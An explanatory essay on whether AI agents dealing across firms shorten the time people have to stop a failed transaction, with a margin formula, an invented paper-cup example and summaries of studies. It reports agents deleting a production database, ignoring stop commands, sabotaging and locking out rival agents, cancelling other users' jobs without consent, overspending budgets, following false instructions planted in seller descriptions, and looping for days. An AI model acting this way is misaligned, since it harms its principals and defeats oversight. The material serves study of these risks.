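# Whether AI agents transacting across organizations shrink the window for intervention

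## What is the window for intervention?

The window for intervention is the time someone has to notice that a transaction has gone wrong, decide what to do and stop it before the goods have left or the money can't be recovered. Businesses and consumers have begun to hand buying, selling, negotiating and paying to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Some of these agents deal with other organizations' agents. One argument is that this shrinks the window, because the agents react to one another quickly and no single operator can see or stop the whole process.

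### Agents, principals and counterparties

An AI agent is a language model inside a software loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and starts again. The model does the planning. The software around it, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions, such as a database query or a purchase order, and feeds the results back to the model. For example, an agent restocking a shop looks up the stock, asks two suppliers for prices, reads the replies, orders from the cheaper one and checks for a confirmation. If none comes, it tries something else. The harness can also include checkpoints where the agent waits for a person's approval.

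The principal is the person or organization an agent acts for, here the shop. The counterparty is the other side of the deal, either a person or another firm's agent. Two agents are coupled when what one does changes what the other does next, through messages or something they share, such as a market price or a limited stock. If both agents belong to one company, its management can control both. Reid and colleagues point out that organizations lose this control when the agents belong to different firms, and that each organization's logs and monitoring stop at its own boundary.

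Most deployments had not gone that far by mid-2026. The software company Pactum runs agents that negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within set limits, but people still negotiated for the suppliers. In a June speech, *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) said that consumers and merchants had mainly used agents for recommendations, while people still carried out the transaction. Technology firms, payment systems and merchants were already working to automate that last step. She thought it unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for every action.

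### The stages of a transaction

A transaction passes through five stages, and mistakes generally get harder to reverse at later stages. One side first makes an offer, which it can normally withdraw. Commitment comes when the other side accepts, after which a party that wants to leave needs the other's consent or a clause in the contract that allows it. During execution, the parties do what they promised, such as making and shipping goods. At settlement, a party meets its obligation under the contract, which in most purchases means paying. Finality is the point after which neither side alone can reverse the payment or trade.

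Law and system rules fix that last point. The Committee on Payment and Settlement Systems, in *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*, calls final settlement a "legally defined moment". Until then, a transfer may be provisional, meaning that a party keeps the right to revoke it. This period varies by system, so a mistaken transfer might stay reversible for hours in one and for almost no time in another. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Standards for Central Counterparties* (2012) covers the clearing bodies that stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets. The bank expects them to reach final settlement by the end of the day on which the transfer is due, and within the day or in real time where that is necessary or preferable.

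The window for intervention closes when the harm becomes irreversible, which can be long before or after the payment becomes final. For example, a manufacturer that has cut sheet steel to order has lost the steel, even if the customer's invoice is not due for another month. A firm can still seek a refund or go to court afterwards, but this is usually slower and more expensive than stopping the mistake would have been.

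Three more terms come from financial markets. Algorithmic trading is the buying and selling of financial instruments by programs that follow set rules or fitted models. The FCA, the British financial regulator, uses the term in its glossary for trading where an algorithm determines such things as an order's timing, price or quantity with limited or no human intervention. A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that pauses or slows activity when a measured quantity, such as a fall in price, crosses a threshold. A kill switch is a control that lets an authorized party stop a program or a participant at once.

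### The margin left to people

The window for intervention runs from the start of a failure to the point at which people can no longer prevent its harm or easily undo it. This window can be very short. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classified 695 publicly reported incidents and found 60 in which the failure was visible but nobody had a meaningful chance to stop it. In one, a coding agent deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds.

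Of those 60 incidents, 54 involved high-autonomy systems, which took the lead while people only delegated, approved or watched. High-autonomy cases made up 242 of the 695, so the problem appeared in more than one in five of them, compared with about one in 75 of the rest. These figures describe what people reported to two public repositories, and Wang and colleagues draw no inference from differences in the counts.

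Nine seconds or nine hours means little without knowing how long a response takes. A subtraction makes the comparison:

$$M = T_{\text{final}} - (T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{agree}} + T_{\text{halt}})$$

$T_{\text{final}}$ is the length of the window, from the start of the failure until the harm is final. $T_{\text{detect}}$ is the time it takes to notice the failure, $T_{\text{agree}}$ is the time the firms concerned take to agree on a response, and $T_{\text{halt}}$ is the time a stop needs to take effect. $M$ is the margin left to people. If $M$ is positive, the stop takes effect in time, but if it is negative, the stop comes too late even if everybody behaves sensibly.

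*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on automation in software security, uses a similar test. It compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If the available time is shorter, a person cannot approve each action, and the remaining options are to automate without that approval or not to automate. The test considers a single reviewer, while the margin $M$ also counts the time needed to get other people to agree and to make the stop work.

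$T_{\text{halt}}$ is the part of the window that a firm comes closest to controlling alone, so long as it only has to stop its own agent. Even then the stop can fail. Wang and colleagues recount how a director of alignment at Meta repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone to an agent that was deleting her email. The commands had no effect, and the agent had deleted more than 200 messages by the time she reached her computer and ended the process there.

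Financial rules specify more exactly what a stop can reach. The British rules on *Resilience of Trading Systems* require an investment firm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue to which it connects. This power does not cover trades already executed. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), the venue also has a kill function, which it can use on request when a member is technically unable to delete its own orders. So even here, part of $T_{\text{halt}}$ may depend on the venue.

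Better monitoring at one firm shortens $T_{\text{detect}}$ if the fault is visible in that firm's own records, but it may not help if the fault is visible only when someone compares two firms' records.

The time needed to agree on a stop, $T_{\text{agree}}$, can be close to zero in a firm with a clear chain of command. Between firms, no single firm controls it. In the legal study *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) argues that the phrase "kill switch" hides most of the difficulty, because a working stop also requires settling who may order it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. Firms that haven't settled these questions beforehand have to do so while the window for intervention is closing.

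Some evidence shows what is missing when harm is not stopped, but it does not isolate agreement between firms. Perez had two language models code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, kept 1,213 of them, and found no stop in roughly 80 percent. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element for economic harms was mostly legal or institutional, which would show up in $T_{\text{agree}}$. For agentic systems it was mostly technical, which would show up in $T_{\text{halt}}$. An agent that buys the wrong thing is an agentic system causing an economic harm, so the two findings imply different missing elements for it. The taxonomy of Wang and colleagues does not settle the matter either. It has separate categories for failures that nobody detected, stops that did not work and harm that nobody could repair, but none for firms that could not agree, because it covers what passes between a person and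 an agent.

The remaining variable, $T_{\text{final}}$, depends on the contract, the payment system and how quickly the counterparty acts. A buyer can negotiate for a right to cancel, but the supplier decides how soon to start production.

The formula adds the three response times, which assumes that each step starts only after the previous one ends. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out a similar sequence (detect, understand, decide, intervene) but notes that the steps may overlap, and that an automatic limit can act on a warning sign before anyone understands the problem. A cap on order size doesn't even require detection. $M$ therefore applies to failures that get past such limits, and is, if anything, slightly pessimistic about them because the steps may overlap.

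### An invented example

This example and its times are invented. A café chain's agent tries to buy 40 cases of paper cups. The cup maker's order form counts in pallets of 50 cases, so when the agent enters 40, it orders 2,000 cases. The cup maker's agent accepts within a minute, finds too little coated board in stock and immediately orders more from a paper mill, whose agent also accepts. The mill cuts the board 90 minutes after the café chain's order. No one else can use board cut to that size, so $T_{\text{final}}$ is 90 minutes.

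Each company's records look correct on their own. The café chain has an order for 40 and a confirmation for 40. The cup maker has a valid order from a known customer, and so does the mill. Reid and colleagues call this kind of misreading between organizations a silent failure, because each agent acts on its own interpretation of the same information.

| Minutes | One firm runs all three agents | Three firms run one agent each |
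|---|---|---|
| $T_{\text{final}}$ | 90 | 90 |
| $T_{\text{detect}}$ | 20 | 55 |
| $T_{\text{agree}}$ | 5 | 45 |
| $T_{\text{halt}}$ | 5 | 15 |
| $M$ | 90 − 30 = **60** | 90 − 115 = **−25** |

Suppose one company owns the cafés, the cup factory and the mill. Its monitoring software has data on both the cafés' planned need and the order for board, and flags the mismatch after 20 minutes. A duty manager takes five minutes to decide. One command suspends the agents and cancels the cutting job five minutes later, with an hour to spare.

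With three companies, nobody has both numbers. The error is discovered after 55 minutes, when a clerk arranging trucks at the cup maker calls to ask where 40 pallets should go. It then takes 45 minutes for the café chain to find someone with the authority to cancel, the cup maker to ask the mill, and all three to settle who pays for the lost machine time. The companies take another 15 minutes to cancel one after another, each in its own system. They finish 25 minutes after the mill has cut the board.

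The café chain could have suspended its own agent at minute 56 without asking anybody, but that would have saved nothing, because the order for board no longer depended on that agent. Perez makes the general point that when many actors share control, stopping an activity in one place may leave it running elsewhere.

If the cup maker's confirmation had restated the order as 2,000 cases, and the café chain's software had compared that with the plan, detection might have taken five minutes, and the three firms would have had a margin of 25 minutes. The window also closes later for some losses than for others. If the trucks leave 1,200 minutes after the order, the margin for stopping the delivery is 1,200 − 115 = 1,085 minutes, so the firms lose the board but can still avoid shipping 2,000 cases of cups to cafés that have no room for them.

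The difference between the two columns comes entirely from the boundaries between the firms, which would be there even if clerks had placed the orders. The agents made the chain faster. If clerks had passed the same orders along by email, the orders might not have reached the mill until the next day, which would have lengthened $T_{\text{final}}$ in both columns. Agents might also shorten some of the response times, for instance by checking confirmations that no clerk would read. Firms were slow to stop a deal together long before agents, so this slowness does not by itself count against agents. The narrower question is which of the four terms agents change when they transact across firms, and in which direction.

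## Why might nobody see or stop the whole?

In the paper-cup example, all three firms had valid orders on file, yet none of them could see the mistake or cancel the whole chain alone. A more general argument holds that AI agents will make this kind of situation more common and harder to stop:

1. Agents that belong to different firms react to one another.
2. Each firm sees and controls only its own agents.
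3. Some failures lie in the interaction between agents and not in any one of them.
4. The agents react faster than the firms can coordinate a response.
5. Therefore a harmful pattern can run to completion before anyone with authority over it acts.

No single work makes this exact argument, but several supply parts of it. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn of feedback loops between systems that adapt to one another, which people find harder to interrupt when the systems act much faster than their overseers. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents to transact too fast for direct human oversight, and add that no individual party may have access to the state of the whole system. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) look for risks that arise from interaction and that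 nobody could deduce from the behaviour of individual components.

Reid and colleagues come closest to making the whole argument, since they expect failures to emerge between agents, beyond the reach of any single organization's controls. They also cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 30 countries support. It found that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents fail, and that interactions between agents add further risks.

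### How agents become coupled

Agents can react to one another without exchanging messages. Tomašev and colleagues imagine two personal assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date through a third agent. Each assistant's bid changes what the other must offer to get the room.

Reid and colleagues describe a larger case, in a market such as insurance or energy, with a few sellers and many buyers' agents that are linked to each other only through prices. One seller cuts its price slightly, and many agents switch to it at once. The seller responds by raising its price. The agents then switch to the next-cheapest seller, which also raises its price, and so on around the market.

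For now, this mostly describes where things are heading. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately connected their agents to one another. Customer-facing agents had narrow tasks, and often only one was active at a time. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most of the risks in their survey had not yet emerged. But consumers' agents had begun to use companies' services, and in January 2026 Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets cardholders authorize an agent to complete a purchase.

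A firm can keep its own agents out of cross-organization transactions, but it may still feel the effects of everyone else's. Tomašev and colleagues point out that how far agents' transactions spill over into the ordinary economy depends on many people's choices, and no single actor controls it.

### Who can see and stop what

Whether each firm sees and controls only its own agents depends on who governs them. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

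| | Singular governance | Federated governance | Open environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the rules** | One organization | Several organizations by agreement, or a mediator such as a marketplace | Nobody, though some participants may adopt voluntary standards |
| **Why trust another agent** | It comes from the same organization | The shared framework vouches for it | Only because it can prove its claims |
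| **Who can stop an agent** | The organization can stop all of them | Each organization can stop its own, and a marketplace may be able to suspend any of them | Each organization can stop only its own |
| **Example** | An internal IT help desk | A purchasing agent and a supplier's agent in one marketplace | An agent dealing with unknown sellers on the web |

The tier depends on where a firm chooses to deploy its agent, not on how capable the agent is. Reid and colleagues compare federated governance to aviation. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is routine because a shared framework covers the crossing.

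Inside one company, it is false that nobody can see or stop the whole. It is true in an open environment, where nobody has the authority to order a shutdown across firms. Any proposal for a common halt would have to change that. Under federated governance it is only partly true. A marketplace that hosts every step of a deal can see both sides and suspend either agent. But it can't see deals made elsewhere, and a counterparty can draw an agent away, for instance by sending it a link to another messaging service. Firms also can't count on finding a good framework to join. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the agent ecosystem generally lacks transparency and standardized safety practices.

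The most obvious difficulty is that a firm cannot inspect how a counterparty's agent works, how its owner has configured it or what state it is in. Information also loses context when it passes between organizations. Darius and colleagues describe a scenario in which a welfare office's agent scores an applicant as high risk and passes the score on. The next authority gets the label without the data or the model behind it, so it can't check the judgement. If its own system uses similar data, it will probably reach the same verdict, which then looks like independent confirmation.

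That scenario draws on SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, whose risk assessments could pass to other agencies. Darius and colleagues made up the later stages, and their examples are public bodies. But a fraud warning or a supplier rating could lose its context in the same way when one firm passes it to another.

The same word or number can also mean different things to different firms, as 40 did in the order for paper cups. Reid and colleagues call this semantic divergence. A common message format only partly prevents it, because both agents can fill in a field correctly while their firms attach different meanings to it.

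A firm also can't reverse a deal alone once its agent has committed to it. It needs the other party's cooperation, a dispute procedure or a court, all of which work at human or legal speed. In the margin $M$, opacity and mismatched meanings lengthen $T_{\text{detect}}$, while irreversibility can make $T_{\text{final}}$ shorter than it would be inside one firm.

### Failures that no single agent contains

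Gradient Institute's *New Report Analysing Multi-Agent Risks* warns that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, makes a similar point about safety properties in general, and cites a result that agents that each accept correction can form a group that does not.

Often, though, one agent started the trouble. In a public experiment that Reid and colleagues recount, several agents shared a file system. One agent invented a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied it should contain 93 contacts. The others treated the file as evidence that the list had existed and had recently become corrupted. They all tried to recover it, although people repeatedly told them the list had never existed.

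A check on the first agent might have prevented all of this. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that many of the failures they examine spread or amplify a single agent's fault. The experiment is also a reason not to overemphasize the boundary between firms, because people could see the mistake and speak to the agents, and the agents still carried on.

In other cases each agent makes an error small enough to tolerate. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, now an old model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite they tested whether the model could still answer factual questions about the original article. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 percent to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly 6 percent of the remaining correct answers each time. A reviewer might accept that loss in a single rewrite, but few people would accept the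 final article. A better model would presumably lose less per step, though the remaining losses could still accumulate along a longer chain.

The price-switching example is the clearest support for the premise because every agent in it works as intended. Each buyer's agent finds the cheapest seller and would pass a test run on it alone, since the harm appears only when thousands of agents do this together.

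But interaction doesn't have to end badly. Using an existing classification of emergent behaviour, Darius and colleagues associate stability with a mixture of reinforcing and inhibiting feedback, and instability with only one kind. For example, if buyers had to pay a small fee to switch sellers, many would stay with their current seller after a minor price change, and the cycle might never start. The premise therefore holds for some systems, and whether it holds for a given market depends on what dampens reactions there.

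### Speed and authority

Tomašev and colleagues write that agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people will often be unable to oversee them in real time and will need to set guardrails beforehand. They also expect the pace to increase, because if faster and more frequent bargaining gets people better deals, everyone has a reason to want an assistant that does more of it. They call this high-frequency negotiation, by analogy with high-frequency trading. This is a forecast, and the analogy with trading programs is imperfect.

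The argument needs much less speed than that. What the agents have to outrun is several firms trying to agree, and in the paper-cup example agreement alone took 45 minutes. Few rounds of interaction may be enough. Hammond and colleagues describe a study by Gu and colleagues of simulated networks with up to a million agents, in which a single malicious image spread in a number of steps that grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubles in every round, then starting from one agent it passes a million after 20 rounds:

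$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

Even at a slow one minute per round, the 20 rounds would take only 20 minutes. But this was a deliberate attack, and there is no reason to expect an ordinary purchasing mistake to double every round. Fast decisions also don't always cause harm quickly. An agent can order steel in a second, but the supplier still needs time to cut it.

Firms can slow their agents down too, for example by requiring a person to approve any purchase above a certain value. That works as long as firms keep the rule and the person actually checks. Hammond and colleagues expect autonomous systems to have a competitive advantage over systems with people in the loop, which would give firms a reason to drop the rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed an AI system's suggestions for annotating data and were less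 likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. A clerk with 300 purchases to approve in a morning faces a similar temptation, although spending an employer's money is different from annotating data.

The argument's conclusion also depends on what "authority over it" means. In an open environment, nobody has authority over the whole, so nobody can use it in time, however slowly the agents communicate. Speed matters more under federated governance, where someone may have the authority but use it too late.

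Authority over the whole isn't always necessary, either. The paper mill could have saved the board by refusing the order or asking why it was so large. One refusal in the right place breaks a chain, but one buyer who declines to switch does little to stop the price-switching cycle.

### Markets without an operator

Ordinary markets have never had an operator who sees the whole. The mill needs an order, a price and some reason to expect payment, but it doesn't need to know anything about cafés. It can refuse terms it doesn't like. Firms can insure against losses they can't avoid, and insurers can charge careless customers more or insist on precautions. Firms can also sue whoever caused the harm. On this view, trade mostly works even though the first two premises describe nearly all of it.

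Courts can be slow and still matter, because much of their effect comes before anything goes wrong. Suppose a firm has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $2 million loss through its agent, and expects to pay for it. A safeguard that removes the risk is worth up to $2,000 a year to the firm, even if the lawsuit would take five years. The firm can set a spending limit without seeing the whole market.

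A central operator might also do worse. Tomašev and colleagues argue that weighing many people's preferences can easily be too much for any single coordinator, and that markets are a natural way to spread the work. They cite a traffic control study by Geffner and colleagues, in which a planner with direct control of most vehicles could not find a strategy that was both acceptable to individuals and resilient to competition. In that setting, decentralized competition was essential for the best overall result. The study covers only one model of one problem, and Tomašev and colleagues also want regulation and oversight alongside markets.

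The reply is that refusal, insurance and lawsuits all depend on dealings that humans can read and that move at a human pace. This argument is weakest for refusal, because an agent can turn down an offer above a price limit as fast as another agent can make it. But refusal protects a firm only against deals that look bad, and the order for 2,000 cases of cups looked fine to the cup maker's agent.

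Insurers need to estimate losses, and insurance works best when customers don't all claim at once. New kinds of agents have little loss history to estimate from, and if many of them share a model and therefore fail together, the insurer also faces many claims at the same time. Insurers could still cover these agents, but both problems would make coverage more expensive or narrower.

A lawsuit needs someone to sue, and Hammond and colleagues point out that liability often depends on a person's failure to take reasonable care. If neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or ought to have expected it, neither may be liable, and as of 2025 there was little case law on what they ought to expect. When several agents contribute to the harm, a court also has to divide the responsibility, although existing doctrines such as joint and several liability could help. In the example above, if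 victims could prove the firm's part in only one case in ten, the safeguard would be worth $200 to the firm instead of $2,000.

Reid and colleagues are right that deterrents such as dismissal and liability don't apply to agents, whose identities are transient. But the firm behind an agent can still lose money, customers and its licence. Deterrence fails only where nobody can identify that firm, which is mainly a danger in open environments.

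Hammond and colleagues observe that many social processes work only because there are physical limits on the number of people and how much they can do. Markets may have relied on such a limit without anyone designing it. For example, a thousand customers who have to phone around for a better price won't all switch in the same minute. Even at human pace, refusal and lawsuits protect the parties to a deal better than they protect outsiders. If sellers' agents settle on high prices, the sellers gain and have no reason to refuse, while their customers may have nowhere cheaper to go. Reid and colleagues concede that none of the failures they discuss is entirely new, but they expect the speed, the scale and the number of chances people get to catch a mistake to change.

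The objection is therefore strong for a deal between two identified firms with a clear contract, sensible spending limits and losses that money can repair, where it may not matter much that nobody could step in halfway. It is weak when the counterparty is unknown, the error looks valid to both sides, or the harm falls on people outside the deal. Compensation also doesn't lengthen the window for intervention. A hospital that runs out of a drug because a supplier's agent sold the same stock twice can sue for its costs, but suing won't get it the drug on the day it's needed.

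## What has been observed when agents of different owners interact?

Companies still run few agents that deal with other companies' agents, so most of the evidence comes from simulations and small trials. In some, one side could have spotted the problem in its own records, but in others it appeared only when somebody compared several parties' records or repeated the entire run.

### How much of this exists

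The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 included online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups that sell agents. They mostly used agents in two ways. Inside the company, agents wrote code, did research or arranged meetings, and staff could check the results. Outward-facing agents did narrow, high-volume work, such as extracting information from submitted documents or answering customers' questions from a handbook. When one of these agents passed a case to another, it handed over the whole context, which left little room for misunderstanding. Agents working for different members of staff could still interact by accident, through a shared calendar, document or codebase.

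These were conversations with selected companies, so we can't calculate a percentage from them. But they are consistent with what Breeden observed, that shopping agents mostly recommended things while people paid. She added that trading firms mainly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, and that the Bank of England and its partners were experimenting with simulations to learn what might make trading agents herd.

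Consumers adopted agents faster than companies did. A company's risk and compliance staff usually must approve an agent, whereas a consumer, as Reid and colleagues point out, can simply start using one. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, described in its *Introducing Muse* (2026) as a personal agent that proactively helps people meet their goals. Within weeks, more than 3 million people were giving it at least one instruction a week, according to internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. By late October Meta put the number of users at over 10 million, according to a Ukrainian news report, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026). Meta's chief executive said that about a quarter of the people who had set up a Muse used it every day, and that many of those who bought things through it spent more than $200 per purchase on average.

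These figures count users and purchases, not deals between two agents. If someone has Muse order shoes from an ordinary web shop, only one agent is involved, and the shop's software just takes the order. Still, the growth means more merchants will have agents as customers, whether or not they planned for it.

### Simulations of shared resources

Agents can get in each other's way without bargaining. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied simulated users who shared a resource too small for all of them. The users were researchers sharing an overnight budget for running AI jobs, programmers waiting in a queue to get their code into a release, urgent patients competing for places at a fully booked clinic, or groups arranging a joint food order or trip. Across 77 scenarios, the experiment compared a single agent that served everybody with a team in which each user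 had a separate agent and the agents could message each other.

The single agent did better in every setting. The table gives results for two of the models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. For the first two resources, 100 percent is the best possible result. For the clinic, the figure is the share of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

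| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for AI jobs | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for a release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

The group orders show most directly how a window for intervention can close. In each scenario one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, and any agent in the group could submit the final order. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. In 94 to 99 percent of the teams' completed runs, somebody had sent the request to the agent that submitted the order, but the message reached the text that agent was working from before it submitted the order in only 47 to 67 percent.

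Neither side's records would look wrong in such a case. The first user's agent would have a record of the message it sent, and the other agent would have a record of an order that was valid when it was submitted. Someone would have to compare the two records and their timestamps to see what happened.

A check on the shared platform helped more than reorganizing the team did. Paliskara and colleagues repeated failed runs with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages. With Opus 5, the agents honoured the request in 73 percent of these runs, compared with 46 percent when the researchers repeated them unchanged. Letting only one lead agent check out made almost no difference. The blocking rule needs a platform that all the agents use, so it suits a marketplace better than the open web.

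When the researchers shared a budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 percent in groups of four to 10 percent in groups of sixteen. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. A user would quickly notice a missing job, but runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. The user whose job was lost and the group could therefore reasonably disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

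Separate agents did not always do worse than a single agent. In the clinic, three extra instructions, including one not to send urgent patients elsewhere, raised the Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, well above the single agent. The comparison also favors the single agent more than real business would, since a buyer is unlikely to let one agent act for both itself and its supplier. The runs ended at a deadline or when an order went through, so they don't measure how long a person would have taken to step in.

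Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which users' goals, unlike those in the previous experiment, left no room for compromise. Three agents each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none initially knew about the others. The agents treated each other's changes as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage one another's work. In many runs, one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out.

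Behaviour in a real deployment inspired the test, which Anthropic ran 120 times per model for four hours each. With the newer model Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled when time ran out. Some agents that reached a truce also asked for a person to intervene, which could alert owners to the conflict without any monitoring on their part. Without such a request, an owner would see that something kept undoing their agent's work, but would need the other owners' instructions to understand why.

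A group can also do badly when no single agent's behaviour looks unusual. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between two services, one that could finish six jobs and one that could finish two. In some groups, every agent received the same number before choosing, and in others each agent received a different number. With two of the models tested, agents picked each service about as often under one arrangement as under the other, but the groups' results differed markedly.

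Some arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose that every agent picks the larger service seven times out of nine. If all nine always make the same choice, they finish six jobs when they pick the larger service and two when they pick the smaller one, for an average of

$$\tfrac{7}{9} \times 6 + \tfrac{2}{9} \times 2 \approx 5.1$$

If the agents choose independently, the average is about 7.4. An owner who checked one agent's history would find seven picks out of nine in both cases. Monitoring that agent more carefully would not shorten $T_{\text{detect}}$, because telling the two cases apart requires the timing of every agent's choices.

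### Simulations of buying and selling

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which agents represented both customers and businesses. In the larger version, 100 customers' agents dealt with 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. A customer's agent could search for businesses, ask them questions, receive offers and pay. The experiment scored each purchase as

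$$U = V \times F - P$$

where $V$ is what the order is worth to the customer, $P$ is the price, and $F$ is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. The researchers set $V$ at twice the average price of the items. So an agent that pays $9 for a meal with an average price of $10 scores 20 − 9 = 11. If the customer also wanted outdoor seating and the restaurant has none, the agent scores −9.

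When each agent received the three best-matching businesses to choose from, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. With an ordinary search tool, increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced the customers' total by 4 percent with GPT-4o and by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

Bansal and colleagues suspect that part of the reason is that the agents favored the first offer they received. Depending on the model, they took it in 60 to 100 percent of cases, and they rarely took the third. In the most balanced case, where GPT-4.1 was hiring a contractor, it took the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent.

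A customer loses nothing by taking the first offer if the later ones are no better, but the effect on sellers may matter more. When buyers take the first offer, a seller gains more by answering sooner than by cutting its price, and one that waits for a manager to approve each offer will lose most of its sales. This is the kind of competitive pressure to drop human approval that Hammond and colleagues expected.

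A customer would struggle to notice the pattern, since each purchase looks like a normal order at a plausible price. A business that answers slowly would know only that it keeps losing sales. The marketplace is best placed to find the cause, because it can see when every offer arrived. The experiment did not require anyone to intervene, and it used invented customers and businesses that did not learn from experience. The models are more than a year old, and newer ones might wait longer to compare offers.

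In the same experiment, some businesses tried to manipulate agents by putting false statements in their own descriptions, for example that every customer's agent must choose them or that competing restaurants were under investigation. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to the dishonest business as a result, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune. A customer could find the false statements by reading what the agent had read, but people usually use an agent so that they don't have to.

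Overspending is easier to catch. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a buyer's agent and a seller's agent haggle over real products, from electronics to houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and only the buyer's agent knew the budget, which it was told never to exceed. Across nine models, buyers' agents exceeded the budget at rates from 0.4 percent for GPT-4o mini to 11.8 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Sellers' agents accepted prices below cost at rates of 0.3 to 7.9 percent.

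The buyer can detect an over-budget purchase without information from the seller. An ordinary program that compares the agreed price with the limit before releasing any money could stop every such purchase in a fraction of a second. The researchers set some budgets below the seller's cost, so no acceptable deal existed in those cases, which may have made violations more common than in everyday shopping.

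In other failures, the agents broke no rules. Some buyers' agents revealed a generous budget when the seller's agent asked for it, then paid more than the retail price. Other agents kept haggling after the seller had named a final price, until a 30-round limit ended the negotiation without anyone having to notice the loop.

Zhu and colleagues also studied what happens when one side has a weaker model, using 39 negotiations that every pairing completed successfully. Against a strong seller's agent, buyers with weaker models paid 1 to 2 percent more than a buyer with the strong model did. Sellers with weaker models received 7 to 14 percent less from a strong buyer. Two percent of a $30,000 car is $600, but the buyer's records would show only a completed purchase within budget. The buyer couldn't detect the loss without knowing what a better agent would have paid.

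### Trials with people and real systems

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial from December 2025 in which 69 employees each received $100 and told a Claude model what they wanted to buy and sell. For a week, their agents posted listings and bargained on the company's chat system. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking anyone for approval, and the employees then met to swap the goods. Anthropic ran the same market more than once, which allowed it to compare the runs.

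Three more versions of the market ran at the same time, for comparison only. In two of them, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. For the same item, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more on average, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are large given the median price of $12. One broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and $38 with Haiku.

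The people represented by Haiku, the weaker agent, didn't notice that it was weaker. Participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the result Haiku got them.

Without the parallel markets, the loss could have continued for as long as people kept trading. A company that buys thousands of parts could copy Anthropic's method and test two agents on the same orders, but someone selling one bicycle could not. The trial was small, its participants were colleagues who had volunteered, they traded mostly inexpensive things, and a single developer had made all the agents, so it is weak evidence of how agents behave between competing firms.

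In another mistake from the same trial, an agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The seller's agent had no way to know this, but the employee could tell immediately. Because goods changed hands only when people met, a mistake like this could at least be noticed before the exchange.

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to provoke failures in agents that each had a human owner, an email account, a virtual computer and access to a private chat server. A researcher who owned neither agent told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with a comment and a follow-up question. The two agents kept this up for at least nine days, longer than any other problem in these experiments lasted. During that time they designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux set up a scheduled task to check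 for new messages indefinitely.

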